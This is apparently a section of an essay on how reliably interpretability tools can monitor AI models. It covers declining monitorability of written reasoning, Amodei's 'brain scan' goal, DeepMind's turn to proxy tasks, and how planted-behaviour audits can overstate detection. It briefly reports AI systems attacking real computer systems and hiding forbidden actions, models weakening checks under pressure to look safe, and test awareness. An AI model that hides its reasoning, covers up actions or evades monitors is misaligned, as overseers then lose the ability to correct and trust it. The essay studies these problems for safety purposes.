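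Monitoring activations has become more urgent because it is getting harder to learn what models are doing from what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A detection rate that auditors measured on last year's model may therefore overstate how much they would detect in this year's, at least for methods that depend on written reasoning. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. A model under pressure to look safe may also weaken such checks.

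Some of the Anthropic team's work avoids the problem of interpreting a search that finds nothing, because the investigators already know that something went wrong. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate why. A feature or an NLA description that suggests the cause is useful in these cases even if the tool would have missed most other problems, because the investigators can check the suggestion against what happened.

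### How much to expect from interpretability

Some people have hoped for much more than these modest uses. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the long-run goal as a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would use it alongside other techniques, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and then scans again. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set a goal for Anthropic to develop interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

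Amodei's main argument was that behaviour can't settle the question. Asking a model whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of the concepts in even a small model, which he thought might contain a billion or more.

Whether the 2027 goal would be enough depends on what "most" means. If it means 60% of problems, a clean scan lowers a 10% estimated chance of a problem to 4.3%, which is useful but hardly a reason to trust the model with something dangerous. A scan that finds 99% of problems would justify much more confidence, but developers would need to show that it finds that many.

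Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less hopeful. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one layer of protection among several. Amodei also wants to use the scan alongside other methods, so the two differ over how far it could be relied on. If Nanda is right, $r$ will stay well below 100% for the foreseeable future, and much of the safety will have to come from layers that fail in different ways.

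DeepMind's team has changed its research accordingly. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. It now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a measurable result. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurate their reconstructions were at a given level of sparsity. The researchers now say that it was unclear what an improvement in that score meant, and that they learned far more from practical tests, such as whether SAE features make better detectors of harmful requests.

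Nanda's team proposes a simple check for a proxy task, which is to ask whether success on it would make you believe that you had made progress on the real goal. Their leading example of useful work is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also emphasises proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models. The team doesn't claim that more ambitious research is useless, or that it can't succeed with enough time.

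Researchers could get better at the proxy task without getting better at the real one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of direction, describes this risk as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less closely it is likely to match the real goal.

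Audits with planted behaviours are also a proxy task. Suppose a team improves its tool until it finds 95% of the planted behaviours in a benchmark, partly by exploiting traces left by narrow training. The tool still finds only 40% of accidental concerns. After a clean search, the team would believe that the probability of such a concern had fallen from 10% to 0.6%, when it had fallen only to 6.3%. Neither the benchmark results nor the inspection would reveal the mistake.

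A more hostile critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and better scores together, because work on scores will displace work on understanding. Its example is the NLA, which it says fails at both because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor. It concludes that researchers should commit fully to one aim or the other.

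The complaints about NLAs are fair, but they don't justify the all-or-nothing conclusion. NLA descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data that it could check directly, even though nobody fully understood how the verbalizer worked. A team that gave up measurable tests would have no estimate of $r$ and would have to rely on its own sense of how well it understood the model. DeepMind's researchers were in roughly that position for months while working on SAEs.

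Researchers can make drift easier to notice by having people who didn't build the tool plant new behaviours, and by keeping those behaviours out of the benchmark used to improve the tool. If the tool finds 95% of the familiar behaviours and 50% of the new ones, 50% is the better guess for the share it would find in a real model, and even that may be too high. Somebody also has to keep making new behaviours, because once the developers have used a set to fix the tool, those no longer test it on anything unfamiliar.
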